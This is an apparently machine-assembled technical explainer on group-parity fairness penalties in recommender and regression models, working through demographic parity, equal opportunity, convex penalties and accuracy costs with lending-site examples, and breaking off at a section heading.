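# Fairness constraints in recommendation: what convex group-parity penalties cost in accuracy

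## How recommenders inherit group differences, and what parity requires

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from more than anyone could look through. It learns from what people chose before. For example, a website where members of the public lend small sums to borrowers might train a recommender on its own records to predict which loan requests will find lenders quickly, then put those requests at the top of the page. If lenders have so far preferred shopkeepers to taxi drivers, the system predicts slow funding for taxi drivers and places their requests further down, where fewer lenders see them. Those requests then fill even more slowly, and the site trains the next version on records that include these slower times.

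One family of remedies makes the system treat groups alike on average, even when their records differ. For example, shopkeepers and taxi drivers would get the same average predicted score, or the same share of the places near the top. Equalizing these averages usually makes the predictions fit the records less accurately.

Kiva, a US nonprofit, is one such lending site. By early 2026 it had lent 2.4 billion dollars to 6 million borrowers in 79 countries. Its recommender starts from each lender's history rather than funding speed. According to Robledo Yamamoto, Mattei and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Designing Organizational Justice Indicators for Algorithmic Systems*, Kiva personalises search results using features of the loans a lender funded before, and emails suggestions to lenders who have enough repaid money in their accounts to lend again.

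### From past behaviour to a ranked list

The site first records how users interact with items. Some of this data is explicit, such as star ratings, but more of it is implicit, such as clicks, purchases or loans, from which the site has to infer what people like. A model then learns from the data to predict a score for each pair of user and item, and the system shows each user the highest-scoring items in order. Rampisela (2025) describes these steps in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* and notes that the list is short, often 1 to 20 items, because screens are small. Many models use collaborative filtering, which assumes that people who made similar choices in the past will continue to do so.

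The steps form a loop because the list on the screen limits what a user can click on next, and those clicks become training data (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020, *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*). Bias can enter the loop at several points.

A recommender can inherit group differences from gaps or errors in its data. *Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "statistical bias" for data that misrepresent the population because some people are missing or recorded wrongly. If a lending site's lenders come mostly from one country, its data contain little information about what lenders elsewhere would fund.

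A group difference can also come from what the system showed people. A loan that no lender saw has no clicks, and a model that treats the missing clicks as dislike will score it too low. Users also see the top of a list first and tend to trust it, so a click there is weaker evidence of liking than a click further down.

Bias in the data can also arise because users decide for themselves which items to rate. Chen and colleagues cite a survey in which Marlin and co-workers asked users to rate randomly selected items, then compared the results with ratings of items the users had picked themselves. People tended to pick items they liked, and were more likely to rate very good or very bad ones.

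Better sampling would fix much of this, but not what Li and colleagues call pre-existing bias, where the data accurately record biased decisions. Their example is a recruiter who tends to hire people of one race. A hiring model trained on those decisions will favour people of that race, even if the records are complete. The lenders who pass over taxi drivers are another example, if one thinks they shouldn't.

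Deleting the group label from the data does not remove group differences, because other features usually reveal the group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call this redundant encoding in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Collaborative filtering often has no demographic data to delete, but it can still learn group differences from behavior. Burke (2017), in *Multisided Fairness for Recommendation*, gives the example of a job site where men click more optimistically than women on high-paying jobs. The recommender would then show men better-paid jobs than equally qualified women, based only on the clicks.

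### Fairness to whom

The job site should be fair to job seekers, who receive the recommendations, and perhaps also to employers, whose vacancies it recommends. Burke calls the first consumer fairness and the second provider fairness. Others use the nearly equivalent terms user-side and item-side fairness. User-side fairness usually concerns the quality of what different users get, such as whether women see worse job postings than men. Item-side fairness concerns the attention that borrowers, sellers or applicants receive, which the literature calls exposure. A site can need both, as in Burke's example of a rental site that should show minority tenants the same sort of homes as white tenants and send well-qualified tenants to minority landlords as often as to white ones.

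On a lending site the borrowers are the items. Burke used Kiva, which then had no personalised recommendations, as his example of a purely item-side problem, reasoning that its lenders are in effect donors and gain nothing from the match. That reasoning seems incomplete, because lenders do care where their money goes. *Personalizing Fairness-aware Re-ranking* (2018) points out that some are strongly interested in particular borrowers while others are happy to look around, so the same correction hurts some lenders' recommendations more than others'. Borrowers differ from lenders in being passive. They have to wait for someone to see their request, while a lender who dislikes the list can search again.

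### Demographic parity and equal opportunity

A fairness rule needs groups to compare. A set of people or items whose treatment is at issue is usually called a protected group, and it may be defined by gender, region or, for loans, the sector of the business. The invented table below has eight loans, four for shops and four for transport. The third column shows whether lenders funded the loan quickly. The other columns show three ways of choosing which loans to promote to the front page.

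| Loan | Sector | Funded fast | Follow the record | Two per sector | Two per sector, careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shop | yes | promote | promote | promote |
| 2 | Shop | yes | promote | promote | promote |
| 3 | Shop | yes | promote | – | – |
| 4 | Shop | no | – | – | – |
| 5 | Transport | yes | promote | promote | – |
| 6 | Transport | no | – | promote | promote |
| 7 | Transport | no | – | – | promote |
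| 8 | Transport | no | – | – | – |

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, requires that the decision be independent of the group. Write $\hat{Y}=1$ for "promoted" and $A$ for the group, here 0 for shops and 1 for transport. Then

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1).$$

Equal opportunity, which Hardt and colleagues proposed as an alternative, applies the same test only to cases with a good recorded outcome, $Y=1$:

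$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=0) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=1).$$

A recommender that follows the record promotes three quarters of the shop loans and one quarter of the transport loans, so it fails demographic parity. It satisfies equal opportunity because it promotes every loan that lenders funded fast, in both sectors. Promoting two loans per sector achieves demographic parity, since half of each sector's loans are promoted. But it fails equal opportunity because it promotes only two of the three fast-funded shop loans, while promoting the only fast-funded transport loan.

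Hardt and colleagues raise two objections to demographic parity. The first is that it does not guarantee fair treatment, since a system can choose well in one group and badly in the other as long as it selects the same percentage of each. For example, the rule in the careless column achieves perfect parity but does not promote the one transport loan that lenders wanted. Hardt and colleagues add that such a result can arise without malice when the training data contain few examples from one group. The second objection is that parity can rule out a perfect predictor. In the table, any rule that promotes equally many loans from each sector must disagree with the record on at least two of the eight loans, because the shops have two more fast-funded loans than the transport businesses. A perfect predictor always satisfies equal opportunity, however.

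The objection to demographic parity is strong in its leading example, loan default, because repayment depends at least partly on the borrower. Fast funding, however, reflects the lenders' preferences. A system that predicts it perfectly reproduces those preferences and still passes the equal-opportunity test. Someone who thinks those preferences are the problem will want a rule that doesn't use past funding as its standard, and demographic parity is the simplest one available.

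Parity and equal opportunity were both defined for yes-or-no decisions, so they need some adapting for recommenders. Vassøy and Langseth (2023), in *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems*, separate systems that predict ratings from systems that learn to rank. Parity can be adapted by replacing the yes-or-no label with ratings or recommended items. Equal opportunity is harder to adapt, because a predicted rating of 3.7 is neither a hit nor a miss, and the number of hits in a top-ten list depends on the list's fixed length. Mistakes also affect people differently, since a loan applicant is glad to be approved even if the bank should have refused, while a wrong recommendation just gives the user an unwanted item.

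For numerical scores, full demographic parity requires the whole distribution of scores to be the same in each group. Researchers often settle for a much weaker condition, which is that the groups have equal average scores. The parity gap is the difference between the two averages. If one group's two loans score 0.9 and 0.1 and the other group's both score 0.5, the parity gap is zero, but a loan from the first group always ranks first.

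### Measuring accuracy

Researchers mostly test recommenders offline. They hide part of the records, train the model on the rest and compare its predictions with the hidden part. For ratings the standard measure is the mean squared error (MSE). If $r_j$ is the $j$-th of $n$ hidden ratings and $\hat{r}_j$ the prediction for it,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (\hat{r}_j - r_j)^2 .$$

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), so it is on the same scale as the ratings. A model that misses one rating by one star and another by two has an MSE of 2.5 and an RMSE of about 1.58.

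A ranked list needs a measure that takes account of order. Discounted cumulative gain (DCG) adds up the relevance of the items shown, and divides each by a number that grows with its position:

$$\text{DCG} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)} .$$

Here $rel_i$ is the relevance of the item in place $i$, and $k$ is the length of the list. Normalised DCG (NDCG) divides the DCG by that of the best possible ordering, so a perfect list scores 1. Suppose a list of three has relevant items, worth 1 each, in places one and three. Its DCG is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, the ideal order would give 1.63, and the NDCG is 0.92. If the irrelevant item moves to the top, the NDCG falls to 0.69. A fairness step that changes the item in first place therefore lowers NDCG far more than one that only reorders items lower down.

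All these figures measure agreement with the recorded data. Chen and colleagues compare the average error over the recorded user-item pairs with the average over all possible pairs, which is what a site's operators want to know. The first is an unbiased estimate of the second if the recorded pairs are a random sample of all pairs, but they seldom are.

### Where to intervene

A designer can change the data before training, the training itself, or the finished list. Changing the data means relabelling or rebalancing the records. Any model can then learn from the result, though Li and colleagues warn that the loss of accuracy is hard to predict. Changing the finished list, or re-ranking, moves items up or down without altering the model. Hardt and colleagues favour a correction after training because it spares an organisation from rebuilding a complicated system, but their method requires knowing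 each person's group at the moment of decision.

Methods for reducing bias most often change the training, at least in studies of bias that builds up over repeated rounds of recommendation. Of the 24 such studies reviewed in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), 17 changed the training, two the data, three the output, and two the system's architecture. *When Popularity Fails* (2026) criticizes existing methods for typically acting too late, once the model has already learned from biased logs. That criticism is fair to re-ranking but less fair to methods that act during training, although they too have only the biased logs to learn from.

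### Penalties, constraints and convexity

Training means searching for the model parameters $w$ that make a loss $L(w)$, such as the MSE, as small as possible. Let $U(w)$ be some measure of unequal treatment, for instance the square of the parity gap. A fairness penalty adds it to the loss, so that the search minimises

$$L(w) + \lambda\, U(w),$$

where the penalty weight $\lambda \ge 0$ sets how much inequality counts against error. A fairness constraint instead minimises $L(w)$ alone, but only among parameters for which $U(w)$ stays below a chosen limit.

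The eight loans show the difference. Suppose a crude model gives every shop loan the same predicted chance of fast funding, $a$, and every transport loan the same chance, $b$. With no fairness term, the best predictions are the recorded shares, $a = 0.75$ and $b = 0.25$, and the MSE is 0.1875. The constraint $a = b$ moves both to 0.5 and raises the MSE to 0.25. The penalty $\lambda(a-b)^2$ gives a result in between, leaving a gap of $0.5/(1+4\lambda)$. At $\lambda = 1$, the gap is 0.1 and the MSE is 0.2275. A larger weight shrinks the gap further but never closes it.

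In this example one can find the best answer by hand. With thousands of parameters a computer has to search, usually by small downhill steps, and it may stop in a hollow that is not the lowest point. Convexity rules that out. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, define a function $f$ as convex if its domain is a convex set, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, and if for any two points $x$ and $y$ in it and any $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

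$$f(\theta x + (1-\theta) y) \le \theta f(x) + (1-\theta) f(y).$$

The straight line between two points on the graph of a convex function never passes below the graph. This is why any local minimum of a convex problem is also a global one. If $x$ were a local minimum and some other permitted point $y$ had a lower value, we could move a small step from $x$ towards $y$. By the inequality, the value there would be at most a weighted average of $f(x)$ and the smaller $f(y)$, so it would be below $f(x)$, and $x$ could not be a local minimum. The function $x^3 - 3x$, which is not convex, has a local minimum at $x = 1$ but falls without limit as $x$ goes towards minus infinity.

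Convexity helps isolate a fairness penalty's effect on accuracy. If adding the penalty raises a model's error, the cause could be the fairness requirement or a search that got stuck at a worse solution. Solving a convex problem fully rules out the second explanation.

A convex loss plus a convex penalty with a non-negative weight is also convex, so the two parts can be checked separately. For constraints to preserve convexity, an upper limit must apply to a convex function, and an exact equality must be affine, meaning linear apart from a constant. A group's average score meets these conditions when the model is linear in its parameters. The share of a group that scores above a cut-off does not, because it jumps as the parameters change. This is one reason to define parity by average scores rather than final decisions.

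## Convex penalties for unequal predictions

Calders, Karim and colleagues (2013), in *Controlling Attribute Effect in Linear Regression*, were the first to study linear regression under constraints that limit the influence of an attribute such as gender. They minimised squared error while controlling differences between groups in either average predictions or average errors, and they derived formulas for the resulting models. They also allowed for the part of a gap explained by an accepted factor, which on a lending site might be loan size.

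Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *A Convex Framework for Fair Regression*, used three penalties instead of hard constraints. The penalties differ in how much an advantage for one member of a group can offset a disadvantage to another.

### Individual, group and hybrid penalties

A linear model multiplies each of a person's features by a weight and adds up the results. If $x_i$ is the list of person $i$'s features and $w$ the list of weights, the prediction is $w \cdot x_i$. Berk and colleagues choose the weights that minimise

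$$\ell(w) + \lambda f(w) + \gamma \lVert w \rVert_2 .$$

The prediction loss $\ell$ is the MSE for linear regression and the log loss for logistic regression, which predicts the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. The fairness penalty is $f$, and $\lambda$ is its penalty weight. The last term penalizes large model weights, which often fit accidents of the training data. Berk and colleagues picked a new $\gamma$ for every $\lambda$ by cross-validation. They trained on nine tenths of the data, measured loss plus fairness penalty on the other tenth, repeated this for each tenth, and kept the $\gamma$ with the lowest total.

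All three penalties compare people across two groups, $S_1$ and $S_2$, with $n_1$ and $n_2$ members. A cross pair is one person from each group, so there are $n_1 n_2$ cross pairs. The individual penalty squares the difference in predictions for each cross pair and then adds up the squares:

$$f_1(w) = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1,\, j \in S_2} d(y_i, y_j)\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j)^2 .$$

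The group penalty adds up the differences first and squares the total:

$$f_2(w) = \Big( \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1,\, j \in S_2} d(y_i, y_j)\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j) \Big)^2 .$$

The hybrid penalty is for yes-or-no records, coded $1$ and $-1$. It computes one squared total for people with a good record and another for people with a bad one:

$$f_3(w) = \Big( \frac{1}{n_1^+ n_2^+} \sum_{(i,j) \in C^+} d(y_i, y_j)\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j) \Big)^2 + \Big( \frac{1}{n_1^- n_2^-} \sum_{(i,j) \in C^-} d(y_i, y_j)\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j) \Big)^2 .$$

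Here $C^+$ contains the cross pairs in which both people have a good record, and $C^-$ contains those in which both have a bad one. The count $n_1^+$ is the number of people in group 1 with a good record, and the other counts are defined similarly.

The similarity weight $d(y_i, y_j)$ makes a cross pair count for more when the two recorded outcomes are close. For yes-or-no outcomes, Berk and colleagues set it to 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't. For numerical outcomes, which they rescaled to have a standard deviation of 1, they used $e^{-(y_i - y_j)^2}$. The weight is then 1 for two people with the same outcome, 0.37 for two people one standard deviation apart, and 0.02 for two people two standard deviations apart.

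Berk and colleagues state the assumption behind this weighting, which is that $y$ describes a person's merit for the task. That is debatable on a lending site. If lenders passed over a taxi driver for no good reason, the weight matches that driver with shopkeepers whose requests really were unattractive, and the penalty pushes their predictions together.

### Four borrowers

Suppose a model has scored two shopkeepers and two taxi drivers. A record of 1 means that lenders funded the loan fast.

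| Borrower | Record | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Shopkeeper A | 1 | 0.8 |
| Shopkeeper B | −1 | −0.6 |
| Taxi driver C | 1 | 0.4 |
| Taxi driver D | −1 | −0.2 |

Of the four cross pairs, only A with C and B with D have matching records. A's prediction is 0.4 above C's, and B's is 0.4 below D's. The individual penalty is $(0.4^2 + 0.4^2)/4 = 0.08$. The group penalty is zero because 0.4 and −0.4 cancel. The hybrid penalty treats the two records separately, so nothing cancels and the penalty is $0.4^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.32$.

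Now suppose lenders had funded all four loans fast and the predictions were unchanged. All four cross pairs would then count, with differences of 0.4, 1.0, −1.0 and −0.4.

| Penalty | Mixed records | All funded fast |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 0.08 | 0.58 |
| Group | 0 | 0 |
| Hybrid | 0.32 | 0 |

The hybrid penalty falls to zero because it lets differences cancel among people with the same record. With yes-or-no records, it is the squared gap in average score between groups among the fast-funded loans, plus the squared gap among the others. It applies the idea of equal opportunity to both outcomes, using average scores instead of decisions. The table also shows that the same $\lambda$ has a different strength under different penalties. With mixed records, the hybrid penalty is four times the individual one only because the individual penalty divides by all the cross pairs, including those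 with zero weight.

### Why all three are convex

The difference $w \cdot x_i - w \cdot x_j$ equals $w \cdot (x_i - x_j)$, which is linear in the weights. The similarity weight depends only on the records, so it stays fixed during training. The group penalty is therefore the square of one linear function, $(w \cdot v)^2$, where

$$v = \frac{1}{n_1 n_2} \sum_{i \in S_1,\, j \in S_2} d(y_i, y_j)(x_i - x_j).$$

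The hybrid penalty is the sum of two such squares. The individual penalty is a sum of $n_1 n_2$ squares, each with a non-negative weight.

It remains to show that the square of a linear function is convex. Take two sets of weights $w$ and $w'$, and let $s = w \cdot v$ and $t = w' \cdot v$. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

$$\theta s^2 + (1-\theta) t^2 - \big(\theta s + (1-\theta) t\big)^2 = \theta (1-\theta)(s - t)^2 \ge 0 ,$$

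which is the convexity inequality. Sums of convex functions with non-negative weights are convex, so all three penalties are. The MSE is convex for the same reason, and the log loss and the size term $\lVert w \rVert_2$ are convex too. The whole objective therefore has no local minimum above the global one.

The individual penalty is convex but can still take a lot of computation. In the Adult dataset, a set of US census records, the smaller gender group has 10,771 people and the larger 21,790, which makes about 235 million cross pairs. Berk and colleagues instead used a random sample of cross pairs, twice as many as there were people in the smaller group. Using more pairs did not improve the results much, and using many more made the solver unstable for the individual penalty.

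### Equal means and the spread within groups

If $d$ is the same for every pair, say 1, the records no longer matter and the group penalty becomes very simple. Each person in group 1 appears in $n_2$ cross pairs and each person in group 2 in $n_1$, so the average difference over all cross pairs is the difference between the group averages. Writing $m_1$ and $m_2$ for the average predictions,

$$f_2(w) = (m_1 - m_2)^2 .$$

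This is the squared parity gap. Driving it to zero gives the equal-means constraint of Calders and colleagues, as Berk and colleagues note.

The individual penalty with constant $d$ contains the same term and two more. Let $p_i = w \cdot x_i$ and split each difference into three parts:

$$p_i - p_j = (m_1 - m_2) + (p_i - m_1) - (p_j - m_2).$$

If we square this and average over all cross pairs, the products of different parts vanish, because deviations from a group's own average sum to zero. That leaves

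$$f_1(w) = (m_1 - m_2)^2 + V_1 + V_2 ,$$

where $V_1$ and $V_2$ are the variances of the predictions within each group. The four borrowers confirm it when all of them have the same record. Both sectors average 0.1, the variances are 0.49 and 0.09, and the sum is 0.58.

The variance terms are a serious drawback. A model that distinguishes attractive from unattractive requests within a sector has to give them different predictions, and every such difference raises the penalty, even if the two sectors are identical. Letting $d$ fall as records move apart helps, because much of the spread among people with the same record is error, but it doesn't fully solve the problem for numerical records. With the exponential weight, even a perfect predictor adds $0.37 \times 1^2 = 0.37$ to the sum for each cross pair whose records are one standard deviation apart, although Berk and colleagues say their penalties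 are small for a perfect predictor.

### The solution for linear regression

With squared error and the group penalty one can write the answer down. Leave out the size term for now, and let $v$ be the difference between the groups' average features, so that $v \cdot w$ is the parity gap. (Any other $d$ changes only $v$.) The task is to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - w \cdot x_i)^2 + \lambda (v \cdot w)^2 .$$

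The penalized regression is ordinary least squares with one extra row of data, which describes an imaginary borrower with features $\sqrt{n\lambda}\, v$ and a recorded outcome of 0. A larger $\lambda$ increases the penalty for predicting anything other than 0 for this borrower.

Let $G = X^\top X / n$ and $g = X^\top y / n$, where the rows of $X$ are the people's features. Setting the derivative to zero gives

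$$(G + \lambda v v^\top)\, w = g .$$

Without the penalty this would be the usual equation $G w = g$, with solution $w_0 = G^{-1} g$. The added matrix $v v^\top$ has rank one, meaning that all its columns are multiples of the single vector $v$. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard rule for inverting a matrix after a rank-one change, then gives

$$w_\lambda = w_0 - \frac{\lambda \delta}{1 + \lambda q}\, G^{-1} v , \qquad \delta = v \cdot w_0 , \quad q = v^\top G^{-1} v .$$

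The penalty shrinks the original gap $\delta$ to $\delta / (1 + \lambda q)$ and raises the MSE on the training data by $q \lambda^2 \delta^2 / (1 + \lambda q)^2$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $q = 4$, these formulas give the results for the eight loans in the previous section, where the sector was the model's only input.

As $\lambda$ goes to infinity, the weights approach $w_0 - (\delta/q)\, G^{-1} v$, where the gap is zero. *Fair Regression under Sample Selection Bias* (2021) solves the constrained problem directly with a Lagrange multiplier and also obtains a closed-form solution. For intermediate limits on the gap, *FADE* (2021) shows that least-squares problems with fairness constraints have equivalent penalized versions, so varying the penalty weight traces the accuracy-fairness frontier.

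Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction*, give the same solution for any number of groups. In their setting, data arrive in a stream, and the system has to estimate $v$ from the same observations it uses to update the weights. Each observation affects the estimated penalty in every later step. Shi and colleagues prove that this adds uncertainty to the final weights that does not average away, so confidence intervals that treat $v$ as known can be wrong.

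### Does a heavy penalty leave only a constant?

Berk and colleagues report that on all their datasets the models converged to the best constant prediction as $\lambda$ grew. They explain this by the fact that a constant prediction makes every penalty zero. That is true, but it doesn't fully explain the convergence, because other models might also make the penalty zero.

With exponential weights, the individual penalty is zero only if everyone gets the same prediction. Every cross-group pair has a positive weight, so a zero penalty requires each person in group 1 to get the same prediction as each person in group 2, which makes all the predictions equal. The group penalty is zero whenever $v \cdot w = 0$. This is one equation, so a model with 128 weights can still vary in 127 independent directions.

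Suppose a lending model has two features. One is $+1$ if the request has a photo and $-1$ if not. The other is $+1$ if the request mentions a vehicle and $-1$ if not. Every taxi driver's request mentions a vehicle, and no shopkeeper's does. Half the requests come from taxi drivers and half from shopkeepers, and half of each group's requests include a photo. If the best weights without a penalty are 0.5 for the photo and −0.3 for the vehicle, the parity gap is 0.6. The formula above changes the vehicle weight to $-0.3/(1 + 4\lambda)$ and leaves the photo weight at 0.5 for every $\lambda$. As $\lambda$ grows, the predictions approach 0.5 for requests with a photo and −0.5 for those without. In this limit, the penalty adds 0.09 to the MSE, while a constant prediction would add 0.34.

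Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, give a general result. They study adaptive tutors, programs that choose a student's next exercise from past answers. Suppose a predictor cannot use the group label itself. The smallest extra error from removing its parity gap is

$$\frac{p_0\, p_1\, \Delta^2}{R^2} ,$$

where $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the groups' shares of the population, $\Delta$ is the gap under the best predictor, and $R^2$ is the share of the variance in group membership that the features explain. In the photo example this is $0.25 \times 0.36 / 1 = 0.09$. Hounzinhin and colleagues show that the quantity also equals the variance of the best predictions times their squared correlation with the group signal, which is what the features reveal about group membership. It therefore never exceeds the cost of giving up and predicting a constant. The two are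 equal only if the predictions vary solely with the group signal, as they did for the eight loans.

The models with a group penalty probably still became constant because of how Berk and colleagues chose $\gamma$. A model that closes the gap exactly on nine tenths of the data leaves a small gap on the last tenth, where the group averages are slightly different. When $\lambda$ is huge, this small gap dominates the score used to choose $\gamma$. A large $\gamma$ reliably reduces the gap by pulling all the weights towards zero. Consistent with this, Berk and colleagues report that the chosen $\gamma$ rose with $\lambda$. If this explanation is right, the constant models come from the tuning procedure, and someone who fixes $\gamma$ in advance can require equal group means and still get a useful model.

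### One model or two

Berk and colleagues fit their models in two ways. The first is a single model with one set of weights for everyone. It doesn't take the group label as an input, and the algorithm uses the label only to compute the penalty during training. The second uses separate weights for each group, $w_1$ and $w_2$. The penalties then contain $w_1 \cdot x_i - w_2 \cdot x_j$, which is linear in the two sets of weights taken together, so the convexity proof still applies. But this method requires each person's group to make a prediction, and it explicitly treats the groups differently.

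If each group has its own model with its own constant term, shifting all of a group's predictions by the same amount closes the gap in average predictions with the least added error. With group shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a gap $\delta$, predictions for the group with the higher average move down by $\delta$ times the other group's share, and predictions for the other group move up by the rest of the gap. This adds $p_1 p_2 \delta^2$ to the error and keeps the order within each group the same. A single model can only use the other features as a proxy for the group. If they are a rough proxy, closing the gap requires changing the weights of features that also carry useful information, which is why $R^2$ appears in the denominator of the formula of Hounzinhin and colleagues. On the six datasets in the Berk study, however, separate models hardly improved the trade-off on new data.

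Whether the correction helps the lower group depends on what the system does with its predictions. A lending site that promotes requests with high scores would show more of the taxi drivers' requests. But a tutor may offer help when the predicted chance of success is low, and Hounzinhin and colleagues point out that raising the predictions for students who are behind would then get them less help.

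A system that has access to each borrower's group can equalize more than the average predictions. Tierny, Charpentier and Hu, in *Decomposing Direct and Indirect Biases in Linear Models Under Demographic Parity Constraint* (2026), call equal group means weak demographic parity and equal group distributions strong parity. The predictions for the four borrowers satisfy weak parity, since both sectors average 0.1, but not strong parity, because the shopkeepers' predictions are more spread out. Assuming that features follow a normal distribution within each group, Tierny and colleagues derive the most accurate linear predictor under strong parity. It subtracts the group's average from each prediction, divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplies by the weighted mean of the groups' standard deviations, and adds the weighted mean of their averages. The same steps would give A and C predictions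 of 0.6 and B and D predictions of −0.4, so even strong parity need not lead to a constant prediction.

*Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity* (2026) covers the intermediate cases. One version of its constraint matches the groups' predictions by rank and allows them to differ by at most $\epsilon$ at each rank. This condition is also convex. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the predictions for the top shopkeeper and the top taxi driver would move from 0.8 and 0.4 to 0.7 and 0.5.

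### Later convex variants

Donini, Oneto and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical Risk Minimization Under Fairness Constraints*, started from equal opportunity for yes-or-no decisions. Because a constraint on the share of good cases that a model accepts is not convex, they replaced the share with the average score. If $u$ is the difference between the two groups' average features, counting only people with a good record, the constraint is

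$$|w \cdot u| \le \epsilon .$$

This puts a hard limit on the gap whose square forms the first half of the hybrid penalty. At $\epsilon = 0$, the weights must be perpendicular to $u$. For a linear model, one can then solve $w \cdot u = 0$ for one of the weights and substitute the result into the model, which drops one feature and adjusts the others. Any standard method can train the resulting model.

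The weak point is replacing decisions with average scores. Donini and colleagues prove that the gap in decisions is at most the gap in average scores plus a second term, which is small if scores and decisions have similar averages within each group. The second term was small in their experiments, where the method beat earlier ones on four of five datasets and was competitive on the fifth. But Shi and colleagues warn that reducing the gap in average scores may not reduce the gap in decisions at all. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) describes an extension to numerical outcomes and attributes that treats nearby values as the same.

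In *Fair Generalized Linear Models with a Convex Penalty*, Do, Putzel and colleagues (2022) wanted one method for numbers, yes-or-no outcomes, counts and multiple categories. Generalized linear models handle all of these by passing the linear score $w \cdot x$ through a function, such as an exponential for counts. The squared gap in average predictions is then not always convex, so they minimise an upper bound on it. This bound is the average squared difference between the linear scores of people from different groups who have the same outcome, or outcomes in the same interval. In matrix form the penalty is $w^\top D w$, which is convex because $D$ is positive semi-definite, meaning that $w^\top D w$ is never negative.

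This is close to Berk's individual penalty with weights of 0 and 1. The main difference is that Do and colleagues divide by the number of pairs with weight 1. Their penalty also splits into a squared gap in averages and a variance term, but they see the variance term as an advantage because it lets the penalty bound gaps in how well the model fits each group, as well as gaps in average predictions. But the bound may be loose. The penalty is positive even when two groups have identical distributions of scores, and Do and colleagues have no theoretical result on how tight the bound is. In their experiments, over repeated random splits of most of their datasets, the method was generally among the best at narrowing the gap in fit while keeping accuracy. It was also quick, taking about 16 seconds for 45,222 people.

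### When a penalty changes the best prediction

A fairness penalty can change which of several imperfect models training selects, or it can change what even a perfectly informed system should predict. Finocchiaro (2023) studies the second effect in *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers*. Property elicitation is the study of which summary of the possible outcomes minimises a given loss. For example, the expected value minimises squared error, and the more likely answer minimises the number of wrong yes-or-no answers.

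Finocchiaro considers a finite set of possible decisions and asks when adding a penalty leaves the best decisions unchanged, whatever the true probabilities. Under mild conditions, this happens only if minimizing the penalty alone gives the same decisions as minimizing the loss, or if the penalty is the same for every decision. A penalty on violations of demographic parity can change the best decisions, because giving everyone the same answer always satisfies parity. Penalties on poor calibration or on each group's average error leave the best decisions unchanged. Both reward accuracy, so they matter only when the model is too simple or too poorly trained to find the best decisions.

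Suppose two loan applicants from different groups have a 0.7 and a 0.4 chance of repaying. The loss is the chance of a wrong decision, averaged over the two applicants. Finocchiaro weights this loss by $1 - \lambda$ and the parity violation by $\lambda$. Approving only the first applicant gives a loss of 0.35 and a parity violation of 1, while approving both gives a loss of 0.45 and no violation. Approving both is better when $0.45(1 - \lambda) < 0.35(1 - \lambda) + \lambda$, or $\lambda > 1/11$. If the second applicant's chance of repaying were 0.6, approving both would be best at any $\lambda$.

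Finocchiaro saw something similar in a German lending dataset, where 73% of people aged 25 or over had a good outcome and 58% of younger people did. Both figures are above one half, so the typical member of either group gets the same decision with or without a penalty. Changing $\lambda$ made little difference to the trained models. Numerical predictions have no such cut-off. With squared error and the equal-means penalty, the gap is $\delta/(1 + \lambda q)$, so any positive $\lambda$ moves the predictions if the averages initially differed.

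## What equal predictions cost in accuracy

Suppose a lending site has equal numbers of transport and shop loans. Transport loans took 12 days to fund on average, and shop loans took 8. Individual loans vary a lot, so a model that predicts each sector's average still has an MSE of 100, or an RMSE of 10 days.

To shrink the gap between the two predictions from 4 days to $b$ days, the model can predict $10 + b/2$ for transport and $10 - b/2$ for shops. Each prediction then misses its sector's average by $(4-b)/2$ days, and the MSE becomes

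$$100 + \frac{(4-b)^2}{4} .$$

If we add a fairness penalty $\lambda b^2$ and set the derivative to zero, we get $b = 4/(1+4\lambda)$.

| Penalty weight λ | Gap in days | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 |
| 0.05 | 3.33 | 100.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 101 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 102.56 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 103.54 |
| towards infinity | 0 | 104 |

These points lie on the accuracy-fairness frontier. A model with a gap of 2 days and an MSE of 103 is not on it, because the site could have the same gap with an MSE of 101. One can trace the frontier for a real model by retraining it with many values of $\lambda$ and plotting the error against the gap.

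The frontier gets steeper towards parity. Closing the first day of the gap adds 0.25 to the MSE, and the next three days add 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75. Halving the gap adds only a quarter as much error as closing it. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *A minimax framework for quantifying risk-fairness trade-off in regression*, prove a general version of this for models that may use the group label. They measure unfairness by squared distances between the groups' whole distributions of predictions. If a share $\alpha$ of the original unfairness may remain, the smallest added error is $(1-\sqrt{\alpha})^2$ times the error added by full parity. Halving the gap in the example leaves a quarter of the squared distance, so $\alpha = 1/4$ and the formula also gives a quarter. With $\alpha = 1/2$ it gives under 9%. In simulations with random forests in *Fair Regression under Approximate Demographic Parity*,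 removing almost half of the gap on test data added about a quarter as much MSE as full parity did.

### From a penalty weight to a limit

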